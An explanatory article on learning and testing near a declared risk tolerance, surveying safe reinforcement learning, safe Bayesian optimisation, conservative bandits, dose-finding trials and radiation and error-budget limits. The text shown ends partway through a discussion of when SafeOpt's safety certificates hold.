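# Testing and exploring close to an allowed risk limit in order to learn faster

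## What it means to use up a risk tolerance

Organisations that run hazardous systems usually decide in advance how much harm they will accept, a limit called a risk tolerance. A hospital that tests a new cancer drug accepts that some patients will suffer serious side effects. The operator of a web service accepts that some requests will fail, and the owner of a warehouse robot may accept that it will occasionally bump into something. Much safety practice keeps risk far below this limit, but some engineers, machine-learning researchers and trial designers deliberately work close to it. They argue that trials near the limit yield information that cautious trials would yield late or never.

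### Terms

*Risk tolerance* here means the largest rate or amount of harm that those in charge have declared acceptable, often written α. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US standards institute's guidance on artificial intelligence, uses the term more broadly for an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. For a learning agent, a program that improves by trying actions and observing the results, the tolerance might be a maximum chance that a trip ends in a collision. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (Arief, Akarma and Irfan, 2026) sets a limit of this kind for a simulated warehouse robot. For a program under test, the tolerance might be a number of failures. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on running online services, gives the example of a service that receives 2.5 million requests a day and can fail 250 of them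 while still meeting its target of 99.99% successful requests. In a drug trial, investigators might decide that at most 25 patients in 100 may suffer a dose-limiting toxicity.

A *dose-limiting toxicity* is a side effect serious enough to count against raising the dose. According to Medical Algorithms, a clinical reference site, grades 3 and 4 on the standard severity scale usually qualify unless doctors can manage the effect, though definitions also vary with how long the effect lasts and whether it reverses. The National Cancer Institute's dictionary defines the *maximum tolerated dose* as the highest dose that does not cause unacceptable side effects. Investigators find it by testing increasing doses on different groups of people. Statisticians need a more exact definition, so they fix a target rate of dose-limiting toxicity and look for either the dose whose rate is closest to the target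 or the highest dose whose rate does not exceed it. These can be different doses. If the target is 25% and two neighbouring doses have rates of 18% and 28%, the first is the dose at 28% and the second is the dose at 18%.

The *certified set* contains the actions, settings or inputs for which someone has a proof, a statistical guarantee or an approval that they stay within the limit. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), a study of small four-rotor aircraft, the set began with controller settings already known to be safe, and the algorithm re-estimated it after each trial. For a program under test, the set could be the range of inputs on which testers have shown that the program behaves as required. In a drug trial, it is the doses that earlier patients took with acceptable side effects. This can be weak evidence that a dose is safe. If a dose has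 a true toxicity rate of 25%, three patients in a row will avoid toxicity 42% of the time.

A *constraint violation* is an outcome that breaks the safety rule, or the amount by which a cost exceeds its limit. *Realized harm* is harm that occurs, as opposed to predicted or simulated harm. In all three settings, a count of violations can misstate the harm done. When the simulated warehouse robot touches an obstacle, it breaks its rule but hurts nobody. Google compares two faults in a contact-management program. In one, profile pictures sometimes fail to load, and in the other, a user's private contacts appear on a stranger's screen. Both could add the same number to an error count, but Google would consider taking the whole service down for the leak. In drug trials, a patient can also be harmed without any violation. *Redefining Dose-Limiting Toxicity* observes that moderate diarrhoea may become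 intolerable if it lasts long enough, and that the usual definition of dose-limiting toxicity leaves out delayed and cumulative effects.

### Near the edge, up to the tolerance, across the limit

"Working close to the limit" can describe three different practices, and evidence about one is easy to mistake for evidence about another.

One way to use up a risk tolerance is to act inside the certified set but near its edge. The quadrotor study used an algorithm called SafeOpt, which keeps a running estimate of the set of safe settings. Within that set, it identifies settings that might beat the best one so far and settings whose trial might enlarge the set, then tries whichever of these has the most uncertain performance. Settings that could enlarge the set tend to lie near its border, so some of the algorithm's trials are there. This should cause no harm if the certificate is right, but if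 the statistical model behind it is wrong, the operators are running a risk they never declared.

Another practice is to accept harm at a rate up to the tolerance. Some harm is then part of the plan. At a tolerance of 5%, for example, a thousand actions may produce about fifty failures even when every guarantee holds. Conformal policy control (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) works this way. It lets a new policy (a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation) depart from a safe one as far as the user's declared tolerance allows.

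Testers can also cross the limit outright in a simulator or a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where failure hurts nobody. The robot of Arief and colleagues learns to navigate a simulated 20-by-20 grid. It can drive through a zone where people pick goods, with a 14% chance of contact there, or take a detour. The people are simulated too, so contacts use up only computing time. The researchers still risk a wrong conclusion because, as NIST cautions, risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in operation. Running the same algorithm with the same contact budget around people in a real warehouse would be an example of accepting harm up to a tolerance.

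### The same 5% under different limits

A tolerance of "5%" is incomplete until someone says what it is 5% of. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common ways to write a safety limit for a learning agent. They differ in whether the limit applies to each step or to a whole run, and in whether it must hold with certainty or only in expectation. For most purposes, it is enough to distinguish per-action, average and cumulative limits.

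Suppose a robot crosses a busy aisle 20 times in a shift. Each time, it can take a detour with no risk or a shortcut with some chance of bumping into someone. Its owner has set a limit of 5%.

| Form of the limit | What must stay at or below 5% | A shift that just complies | Expected bumps | Chance of at least one bump |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per action | The risk of every single crossing | 20 shortcuts at 5% each | 1 | 64% |
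| On average | The mean risk of the 20 crossings | 2 shortcuts at 50% each, 18 detours | 1 | 75% |
| Cumulative | The chance of any bump in the shift | 1 shortcut at 5%, 19 detours | 0.05 | 5% |

The per-action limit rules out the 50% shortcut but allows any number of 5% shortcuts, so a shift of 200 crossings could lead to ten bumps. Under the cumulative limit, the total allowed risk stays the same however long the shift is.

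In practice, per-action limits are often absolute. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives as examples a maximum drug dose at each step and a minimum distance from obstacles. Such limits are hard for an algorithm to respect while it is still learning, and engineers often enforce them with a separate safety filter.

An average limit lets safe behavior at one time offset unsafe behavior at another. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) objects to this. Under the weaker of two standard measures, a drone that leaves its track on one flight can make up for it by flying overly safely on the next, so that its total violation is zero. The warehouse algorithm of Arief and colleagues has the same property. After each run, it adjusts the weight it puts on avoiding contact. At a limit of 5%, a contact raises the weight by 0.95 units and a clean run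 lowers it by 0.05, so about nineteen clean runs offset one contact (the units shrink slowly as the runs go by). The researchers say that the limit holds over time, not for every policy along the way. That may be acceptable when contact only scuffs packaging, but later clean runs don't help a person whom the robot has already hit.

Cumulative limits are easiest to picture when they apply to a quantity that runs out. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the example of an electric car, which must reach the next charging station without using more energy than its battery holds. When the limit is on the chance of failure over a whole run, the designer has to turn it into something that an algorithm can add up step by step. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on humanoid and aerial robots, uses credits. For a run of 20 steps and a limit of 5%, each safe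 step adds 0.05/20, or 0.0025, each unsafe step subtracts 0.9975, and the expected total must not fall below zero. This keeps the expected number of unsafe steps at or below 0.05. The chance of having any unsafe step can never be larger than the expected number of them, so the limit on the whole run holds as well. The method is stricter than it needs to be when failures come in clusters, because one run with ten unsafe steps counts ten times.

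A designer can also divide the 5% among the steps in advance. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) proves that, under a fairly strong assumption about the guarantee at each step, equal shares give the best guaranteed chance of a run with no failure. With 20 steps, that guarantee is 95.1%, only slightly higher than the 95.0% from giving one step the entire allowance. According to the paper, giving harder steps a larger share may work better in practice.

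Real rules often combine the forms. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations many countries follow, judged a dose of roughly 1 sievert over a working lifetime to be tolerable. As the Health Physics Society explains, the commission translated this into an average of 20 millisieverts a year over defined five-year periods, with no single year above 50. A worker who receives 50 millisieverts in each of the first two years and none in the next three complies, but one who receives 21 every year exceeds the allowed average.

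### Ceilings and budgets

A plan that gives every worker 19 millisieverts a year also complies with those limits. Whether it is good practice depends on whether the limit is a ceiling or a budget, which can't be read from the numbers. If it is a *ceiling*, nobody is meant to reach it, and people have a duty to stay as far below it as they reasonably can. If it is a *budget*, they may use it, and an unused remainder can even count as waste.

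Radiation protection has traditionally treated its limits as ceilings. Japan's Ministry of the Environment says that dose limits "do not stand for permissible exposure doses", and that those who manage radiation sources must keep working to reduce exposure below them. In the United States this duty is called ALARA, for "as low as reasonably achievable". In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed replacing it with a graded set of required measures. The proposed rule, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, would also let workers exceed certain annual limits under a planned extension if they stay within multiyear ones. The commission argued in its announcement that ALARA can add cost and complexity without a measurable safety benefit, and stressed that the dose limits themselves would not change. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power*,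 raised the worry that doses could creep closer to the limits. The commission replied that the limits are well below the levels associated with health effects. That may be so, but without the duty to reduce exposure further, the same limit would work more like a budget.

Google treats an availability target as "both a minimum and a maximum", meaning that a service should beat its target only slightly. Its engineers may risk failures up to the permitted amount (the "error budget") to release new features faster.

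An optimisation algorithm will generally use up the risk it is allowed if failing has a lower cost than succeeding, whatever its designers intended. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, show this with a single decision between two options. The first has a cost of 0 and always fails. The second has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. The required success rate is at least 25%. Tossing a coin between the options meets this requirement at the lowest average cost, with a success rate of exactly 25%, although always taking the second option would succeed 50% of the time. A successful run has a cost of 1 under either policy, so the saving comes entirely from runs that fail. The researchers think such a saving makes sense where a violation is reversible, as when an office warms to 26 °C instead of 23 °C, but not for an airliner, where fuel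 saved on a flight that crashes has no value. They propose leaving the cost of failed runs out of the objective, which makes always taking the second option also optimal.

A system may not use all the risk it is allowed, and using more of it may not improve results. *Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests of a spacecraft-inspection agent under several limits on how often it could enter a forbidden zone around its target. The agent entered the zone on 1.9% of occasions with a 5% limit and on 13.3% with a 20% limit. It inspected about the same share of the target in both cases, 98.5% and 98.3% respectively.

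### Four questions for the evidence

A proof about an algorithm, a comparison of software tests and the record of a cancer trial are hard to weigh against one another. It helps to ask the same four questions about each: what did people learn, how much sooner did they learn it, what harm occurred, and who was harmed?

The answer to the question about learning should name something people can use afterwards, such as a better controller, a fault found in a program or a dose for the next trial. A high score during the trials is not enough by itself. "Sooner" needs a unit, such as trials, patients or weeks, and a comparison, ideally with a more cautious method on the same problem. Harm should be measured by what happened to people and property, not by the declared tolerance or the number of violations in a simulator.

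Technical papers most easily leave out who bore the harm, since their formulas contain a single α and don't identify the people affected. NIST describes risk tolerance as belonging to the organisation or person who runs the system, but says the risk that remains after precautions falls directly on users and on the people and communities affected. Similarly, in an early drug trial, the investigators choose the acceptable rate of toxicity, the patients in the trial suffer the side effects, and later patients get much of the benefit of knowing the right dose.

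## What mathematics says about the learning speed that tolerance buys

The egg-dropping problem, a standard exercise in algorithm courses, shows exactly how much faster a tester can learn if she is allowed a few failures. She drops identical objects from a tower with 1,000 levels. An object breaks if it falls from a certain level or higher, and otherwise survives undamaged. She wants to find that level in as few drops as possible in the worst case, and she may break only a fixed number of objects.

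If she may break only one object, she has to start at level 1 and climb one level at a time, which takes 1,000 drops in the worst case. If she skipped to level 500 and the object broke, she could not find the lowest level at which it breaks. If she may break two, she can start at level 45. If the first object breaks there, she uses the second to climb from level 1 to level 44, which makes at most 45 drops in all. If it survives, she goes up 44 levels to 89, then 43 to 132, and so on. Each jump is one level shorter because she has one drop fewer left for the climb that might follow. The jumps can cover 45 + 44 + ... + 1 = 1,035 levels, which is enough for the tower's 1,000.

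The same reasoning works for any number of breakages. Let f(n, k) be the largest number of levels that she can deal with in n drops and k breakages. After the first drop she has n − 1 drops left. If the object broke, she has k − 1 breakages left for the levels below, and if it survived, she still has k for the levels above. Counting the level she has just tested,

f(n, k) = f(n − 1, k − 1) + f(n − 1, k) + 1,

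and f is zero when she has no drops or no breakages. The solution is

f(n, k) = C(n, 1) + C(n, 2) + ... + C(n, k),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i drops out of n. The formula also follows from counting records. A record of n drops is a string of breaks and survivals with at most k breaks, and each possible answer needs a record of its own.

| Breakages allowed | Drops needed in the worst case | Drops saved compared with the row above |
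| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | |
| 2 | 45 | 955 |
| 3 | 19 | 26 |
| 4 | 13 | 6 |
| 5 | 11 | 2 |
| 8 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

Nearly all the speed comes from the first few breakages. A tester who may break nothing can't test at all, since any untested level might be too high. The second breakage saves 955 drops and the third only 26. The ninth and tenth save none, because no method can guarantee an answer in fewer than 10 drops, even if it halves the range each time. How many breakages to allow depends on how bad each one is. If breaking an object is as bad as making 100 extra drops, the worst-case totals for one, two and three breakages are 1,100, 245 and 319, so allowing two is best. Allowing a third would help only if a breakage were less bad than 26 extra drops.

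These numbers depend on three strong assumptions: there is no noise, so one drop shows whether a level is safe; a single threshold separates the safe levels from the unsafe ones; and every failure does the same, bearable amount of harm, however far above the threshold it happens. The last assumption leaves out a drawback of learning faster, which is that the tester may overshoot the breaking point by more. A tester who is allowed one breakage never overshoots it. With two she may overshoot by 44 levels, with three by 171, and with ten she starts near level 500 and may overshoot by almost as much. The size of the overshoot doesn't matter for an egg, but a patient who takes a hundred times the tolerable dose is much worse off than one who takes slightly too much. Patients also respond differently to the same dose, which is one reason statisticians have proved separate theorems about dose-finding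 designs.

### Learning a policy under a cost limit

Machine learning theorists usually study safe learning in a *constrained Markov decision process*. An agent goes through many episodes of H steps each. At every step it is in one of S states and takes one of A actions, which brings a reward and a cost, each between 0 and 1. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The agent doesn't know these probabilities. It looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost per episode is at most b.

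Suppose a robot makes trips of 20 steps with a cost limit of 3, and its safest policy has an expected cost of 1. The difference of 2 is the *slack*, or Slater constant, written ζ.

The number of episodes the agent needs depends on whether its final policy may slightly exceed the limit. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) analyses both cases. Under *relaxed feasibility*, the final policy must earn within ε of the best permitted reward and may exceed the cost limit by up to ε. The paper's algorithm then needs about SAH³/ε² episodes. Under *strict feasibility*, the policy must come equally close to the best reward without exceeding the limit, and the number rises to about SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²). Both figures leave out constants and logarithms.

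The second number is (H/ζ)² times the first. For the robot, H is 20 and ζ is 2, so the strict requirement takes 100 times as many episodes. With ten states, four actions and ε = 1, the formulas give 320,000 episodes without strictness and 32 million with it. The formulas leave out constants that may be large, so these figures are not forecasts.

An algorithm that must not exceed the limit has to aim below it to leave room for errors in its estimates, which reduces its reward. In the worst case, lowering the expected cost by Δ requires the agent to follow the safest policy in a share Δ/ζ of episodes, and it may lose up to H units of reward in each of them. To keep the average loss per episode within ε/2, the margin Δ can be at most ζε/(2H), which is 0.05 for the robot. Under relaxed feasibility, Liu and colleagues loosen the limit by ε/2, or 0.5. The strict version therefore has to estimate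 costs ten times as precisely, which generally takes a hundred times the data.

A better algorithm could not avoid this. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, had already proved a matching lower bound for agents with a simulator that can sample the result of any action in any state. The bound also applies to agents that learn from real episodes, because they have less freedom. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, found the same kind of gap for agents that run indefinitely with limits on their average cost per step. There the factor is 1/ζ². The robot's slack of 2 over 20 steps is 0.1 per step, so the factor is again 100.

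Much of the extra data is needed for high reward rather than for compliance. A designer could set the relaxed algorithm's limit to 2 when the robot's real limit is 3. With ε = 1, the returned policy would then comply with the real limit after the smaller number of episodes. By the argument above, however, it might earn up to 11 units less reward, out of a possible 20, than the best permitted policy.

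### Which harm the tolerance covers

The tolerance ε in these results applies to the policy that the algorithm returns. It doesn't set how many accidents the agent may have during training, even though the algorithm learns by trying out policies in the environment. A returned policy that exceeds its limit by 1 can keep doing so in every episode after training. Over a million episodes, the excess would total a million units, and the designer would have to weigh this against the 31.7 million training episodes saved.

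Liu and colleagues separately bound the violation during learning. They subtract the limit from each episode's expected cost, add up the differences, and count the total as a violation if it is positive. Safe episodes can therefore offset unsafe ones, as they did for the drone that left its track.

Offsetting also applies to the returned policy, which is a mixture. Before each trip, the agent draws one of the policies it used during training and follows it. Even under strict feasibility, only the average over these draws has to comply. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, the source of the drone example, traces the problem to the optimisation method. Like the warehouse robot's algorithm, these methods keep adjusting the weight they put on cost. The policies can keep swinging around the best one, so their average settles but the individual policies do not. With an added term that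 damps the swings, the researchers proved that violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes, even when no offsetting is allowed.

### Minimum prices in violation and regret

An agent that starts with no knowledge of what is safe can't avoid violations altogether once safe episodes no longer cancel unsafe ones. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, Xiong, Du and Huang (2023) study agents that must avoid unsafe states at every step, such as a robot that must not hit a wall. Each visit to a state whose cost exceeds the limit adds the excess to the total violation, which never decreases. The researchers prove that any algorithm whose *regret* (the reward it loses compared with the best permitted policy) is always below about 4% of the maximum possible reward must, on some problem, accumulate violation of order √(ST), where S is the number of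 states and T is the total number of steps. Quadrupling the number of steps would then roughly double the violation.

A rough calculation explains the square root. Suppose the agent gets noisy cost readings and a state exceeds the limit by d. The agent needs about 1/d² visits to tell it from a safe state, and each visit adds d to the total violation, so the state contributes about 1/d. A state that is over the limit by 0.1 takes about 100 visits and contributes about 10, while one that is over by 0.01 takes about 10,000 visits and contributes about 100. In a run of T steps, the agent can visit each of S states about T/S times, so the total violation is largest when each state exceeds the limit by about √(S/T). The total is then about √(ST).

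The unavoidable violation thus comes mainly from states barely over the limit. If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least a fixed amount, Xiong and colleagues' algorithm eventually learns to avoid them all, and its violation stops growing apart from logarithmic terms. Whether the small violations matter depends on what the limit is meant to prevent. Ten thousand visits at 0.01 above a temperature limit may do no damage, but if crossing the limit is itself the harm, as when a robot touches a person, each of the 10,000 visits is harmful.

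Xiong and colleagues also prove a minimum for regret. Any algorithm whose violation grows more slowly than T must lose reward of at least order √(HST) on some problem, even if that problem would be easier without the safety rule. Their algorithm roughly reaches both minimums at once, as far as S and T are concerned, so the minimums don't imply that an agent can keep gaining reward by allowing more violation.

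A trade-off between violation and regret appears when the agent has to keep its violation below order √T. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) constructs two simple problems, each with a single state and one constraint. An algorithm with less violation than order √T on one of them must have regret of at least order √T/ρ on the other, where ρ is the slack and T now counts episodes. If violation of order √T is allowed, the paper's first algorithm achieves regret of order √T whatever the slack. Tolerating that much violation can therefore reduce regret about tenfold at a slack of 0.1 and about twofold at a slack of 0.5. As with strict feasibility, tolerance helps most when even the safest policy is close to the limit.

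### When a safe set cannot grow

An agent that must comply with a safety constraint in every round needs to start with actions it knows are safe. Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, give it an initial set of such actions and ask whether it can learn enough from them to certify better ones. Sometimes it can't. Suppose the agent knows exactly how every action in its certified set behaves, but nothing it knows proves that any action outside the set is safe. If the best action inside the set is worse than the best safe action outside it by an amount c, the agent can never leave the set and loses at least c in every round compared with that better action. Over 10,000 rounds with c = 0.1, it loses at least 1,000 units, and a longer run doesn't reduce the average loss.

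Sridharan and Yoo's simplest example has one safe action, zero. The cost of any action is an unknown multiple of its size (in several dimensions, a weighted sum of its components), so zero always has zero cost. The agent can repeat this action forever without learning anything about the others. If it may instead take any action up to a size r, it can learn the weights from the measured costs. They give an algorithm for this case with regret of order √T/r, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the number of dimensions. Halving r doubles this bound.

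Working near the edge of a certified set therefore helps only if results there provide information about what lies outside it. SafeOpt, the algorithm from the quadrotor study, gets this information by assuming that similar settings perform similarly. Without such an assumption, the agent has to accept some risk of violation to make progress. Sridharan and Yoo show that much of the difficulty disappears when the constraint values only have to stay small in total. The agent can then try any action that might still be safe and drop it once the evidence suggests otherwise. Whether the agent can learn at all depends on this tolerance, just as it depends on allowing a first breakage in the egg problem.

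### Exploring with savings

A company that tries new strategies can use earlier income to cover its losses when they fail. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) turned this into a mathematical problem in *Conservative Bandits*. In a *bandit problem*, a learner repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the result of the option it chose. In the conservative version, one option is the company's existing strategy, and revenue must stay above a fixed baseline throughout the experiment.

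*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) gives the usual form of the rule. At every time t, total reward must be at least (1 − α) times what the default option would have earned by then. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) interprets a large α as a manager's willingness to take risk.

Suppose the default strategy earns $100 a day and α is 5%. The company's average revenue must then never fall below $95 a day, so each day with the default strategy leaves $5 to spare. An untested strategy might earn nothing, so the company can try one only when it can afford a day without revenue. That takes 19 default days, which earn the $1,900 required by the end of day 20. With α at 10%, the wait is only nine days, so doubling the tolerance roughly doubles the rate at which the company can explore.

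Finding a better strategy speeds up learning further. If the company finds one that earns $120 a day, it saves $25 a day and can pay for the next trial after four days. The tolerance thus matters most early on, before the company has found anything better than its default. Wu and colleagues prove that their algorithm for options with stable average rewards is close to the best possible. When rewards can change arbitrarily, the constraint appears to reduce rewards more, at least for the algorithm they studied.

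*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter rule, under which the expected reward must reach (1 − α) of the baseline in every round. The company could no longer risk a whole day's revenue on a new strategy, however long it had waited. But if it can divide its customers, it may send 5% of them to the new strategy every day, starting on the first. In the worst case it still expects to earn $95 a day. It explores at the same average rate as under the cumulative rule and never risks more than a small part of a day's revenue.

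The safe algorithm of Stradi and colleagues divides episodes in a similar way. It requires a policy known to be strictly within the limit, along with that policy's cost, and before each episode it chooses at random between this policy and a more promising one. At first it treats the alternative as having the worst possible cost. For the robot with a limit of 3, a safe policy that costs 1 and a worst possible cost of 20, it uses the safe policy with probability 17/19 and explores with probability 2/19, so the expected cost is 17/19 × 1 + 2/19 × 20 = 3. As the algorithm learns more about the alternative, it can explore more often. In every episode, the cost averaged over the random choice stays within the limit, but an exploratory trip may still cost 20.

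In this calculation, the chance of exploring is the slack divided by the difference between the worst cost and the safe policy's cost. If the worst cost of a trip were 2,000 instead of 20, the robot could explore on only about one trip in 1,000, and if no one could set an upper limit on the cost, it couldn't explore at all.

### Errors that later success cannot repair

Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, observe that guarantees of zero violations in work on safe fallback actions, including conservative bandits, generally assume that a single step can do only limited harm and that the fallback meets the constraint by a known margin. They drop the first assumption. In their model, an agent sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or acts, for a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The agent knows that acting is beneficial in the most familiar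 situation and that the reward for acting changes by at most L per unit of distance from that situation.

In this model, one careless trial can have an infinite expected loss. Suppose the first input is at distance 2 with probability 1/2, at distance 4 with probability 1/4, at distance 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the average distance, which is therefore infinite. If the reward for acting is 1 minus the distance, an agent that always acts on its first input has infinite expected regret, although three times out of four it loses at most 3 units. A tester who had seen only a few trials would probably think the risk acceptable. Liaw and Plaut prove the result for any distribution of inputs with an infinite average distance, and say that the proof is easy to adapt to agents that abstain for a fixed number of rounds before they explore.

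Caution doesn't always help either. Imagine 1,000 rounds in which every input is at distance 1,000. Acting always earns 1 in one possible world and 1 minus the distance, or −999, in another. The agent can find out which world it is in only by acting. If it tries once and is in the bad world, it loses 999. If it never tries and is in the good world, it misses out on 1,000. No algorithm can guarantee that its average loss per round shrinks towards zero under these conditions. In a more extreme version, which the researchers call the "Heaven or Hell problem", one action has unlimited benefit and another has unlimited harm, and the agent can only guess which is which.

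Liaw and Plaut do find a way to learn when most inputs are reasonably familiar. Their algorithm draws a boundary around the familiar situation at a distance equal to the natural logarithm of the number of rounds, and always abstains beyond it. Inside the boundary, it acts unless the evidence shows that acting is harmful in that area. For a million rounds the boundary is at about 14, so with L = 1 no trial can do much more than 14 units of harm. The algorithm explores only where it can cap the harm, whatever the average rate of harm.

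For any fixed distribution of inputs, the average loss per round eventually falls towards zero, but this may take very long. With one input feature and the constants set to 1, the main term of the bound is about 1.9 million after a million rounds, while an agent that never acted would lose at most 1 million. The guarantee becomes better than never acting only after tens of millions of rounds, and later still with more features. The algorithm also needs to know L, which in practice someone would have to estimate without trying the dangerous inputs.

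The researchers acknowledge that even these errors are irreparable only relative to the length of the run. A loss of 1,000 ruins a run of 1,000 rounds but hardly matters in a run of a billion. They suggest that future work might represent catastrophes as trap states, which an agent can enter but never leave.

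## Experiments with algorithms that explore up to a safety limit

Since 2015 researchers have tested SafeOpt, the algorithm from the quadrotor study, and several successors, mostly on artificial functions and simulated robots.

### How SafeOpt chooses a trial

SafeOpt searches for the setting with the highest score while trying to avoid settings that score below a safety threshold. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) describes its steps. An engineer supplies at least one safe setting and a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how steeply the score can change between settings. After every trial, the algorithm updates a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a best estimate and a standard deviation for the score at every setting, including untried ones. It then adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from each estimate to get upper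 and lower bounds on the score.

For example, a drone controller might have a single dial and a score that must not fall below 0. The score can change by at most 2 per unit on the dial. The engineer knows that position 5 is safe, and after some trials there, the bounds on its score are 0.6 and 1.0. Even if the true score at 5 is only 0.6, it can't fall below 0 within 0.3 units, so the algorithm certifies every position from 4.7 to 5.3 as safe.

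It then lists the certified positions that might have the best score, meaning those whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the set. It also adds the positions that might enlarge the set. Suppose the bounds at 5.3, the edge of the set, are 0 and 1.6. A true score of 1.6 would certify everything up to 6.1, so 5.3 qualifies. Position 5 also qualifies, since a score of 1.0 there would certify everything up to 5.5, but its bounds are only 0.4 apart. The algorithm tries the listed position with the widest gap between its bounds, which here is 5.3. If the trial narrows those bounds to 0.8 and 1.0, the certified set grows to 5.7 and the next round begins.

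With high probability, SafeOpt ends up at the best setting it can reach through such steps. It can't jump over a stretch of unsafe settings, even if the settings on the far side are better.

Engineers have used SafeOpt and its variants to tune flying robots, and Fiedler and colleagues mention automated deep brain stimulation as another use. In medical uses, the algorithm might adjust the strength of a treatment and score each setting by the patient's comfort, so wrongly certifying a setting as safe would hurt the patient.

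### Whether trials belong at the edge

SafeOpt tests settings at the border of the set it has certified as safe, whether or not anything useful lies beyond it. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) consider this wasteful in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*. In their example, StageOpt, a variant of SafeOpt, keeps testing next to the safety threshold even though the certified set already contains the best setting.

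Their own algorithm, GoOSE, lets an ordinary optimiser that ignores safety propose the next trial. If the proposal is in the certified set, GoOSE runs it. Otherwise it tries certified settings that could help to certify the proposal. It continues until it succeeds or establishes that it can't certify the proposal at the chosen accuracy, in which case the optimiser has to propose something else. GoOSE therefore still explores the edge, but mainly the part on the way to a promising setting. In the worst case, it explores as much of the safe region as the older methods do.

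On randomly generated functions, GoOSE approached the best safe setting in fewer trials than SafeOpt and StageOpt. Its advantage was clearer with two parameters to tune than with one. With one parameter, the range certified as safe has only two ends, whereas the 25-by-25 grid used to test two parameters has 96 squares on its border, many of them irrelevant to finding the best setting.

Turchetta and colleagues also had simulated agents look for a safe route to a target. In 800 artificial worlds, GoOSE found its first route with about 40% of the measurements needed by a baseline method without a target. On terrain maps from 16 places on Mars, it needed 30%. A competing algorithm called SEO needed 38% on Mars, but it did only 0.7% as much driving as the baseline, compared with 12.7% for GoOSE. Which of the two was more efficient depends on whether measuring or driving uses more resources. SEO,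 however, can't guarantee that it will find a route when one exists. The researchers set the slope limit at 25°, which left a five-degree margin below the 30° the rover can climb.

The algorithm in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2026) chooses trials for the information they are expected to provide, rather than aiming for the edge of the certified set. For each certified setting, it calculates how much a trial there would reduce, on average, its uncertainty about whether some other setting is safe. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is 0.69 for a setting with an even chance of being safe and 0.06 for one with a 99% chance. It also calculates how much the trial would reveal about the best score within the certified set, and it chooses the trial with the largest value of either kind.

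The border is a good place to test by this measure too. The 2024 preprint of the paper describes a test with a simulated pendulum that had to stay below a speed limit. At every stage shown, the calculation picked a point on the border of the certified set. A rival method searched only for the best score among certified settings. It did about as well as SafeOpt when score and safety were the same function, because promising settings then often lay near the border. When the two were independent, it did very poorly, because nothing directed it to the border and its certified set hardly grew. This is the best evidence in these papers that an algorithm should sometimes run trials just to enlarge the set.

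The new method did about as well as SafeOpt on random functions and on a simulated rotary pendulum. It was faster than SafeOpt when measurements were noisier in one half of the search space, because SafeOpt doesn't account for such differences when choosing trials and so wasted measurements in the noisy half. An optimiser with no safety rule was faster than both on the rotary pendulum. On random functions, it found better settings than the safe methods could reach, but violated the limit hundreds of times as often as SafeOpt.

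All these comparisons count trials without measuring how good their results are. Losalka and Scarlett (2024), in *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, point out that enlarging the certified set may require trying many settings that are safe but give poor results. In an early drug trial, each of those settings is a treatment given to a patient, so some patients may receive a dose that is within the safety limit but does not help them.

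Their remedy applies when risk rises steadily with one variable, as toxicity often does with dose. Suppose that a drug combination is certified safe up to a dose of 0.4. Its toxicity there is at least 0.20, the limit is 0.30, and toxicity rises by at least 0.5 per unit of dose, so no dose above 0.6 can be safe. If the benefit at 0.4 is at most 0.5 and rises by at most 1 per unit, it can't exceed 0.7 at any safe higher dose. Once another combination has a proven benefit of 0.7 or more, the algorithm doesn't need to find this one's highest safe dose. The rule requires knowing both rates of increase, which would be hard to establish for a new drug.

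### When the certificate is wrong

A SafeOpt certificate holds only if the true score lies between the model's bounds, and their width depends on the multiplier of the standard deviation. For the bounds to hold everywhere with probability 1 − δ, a widely used theorem sets the multiplier to

B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

Here R describes the noise and γ is the most information that the trials so far could have provided. B must be at least as large as the true function's *norm*, a number that reflects how large and rough the function is. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive B from what engineers normally know about a machine.

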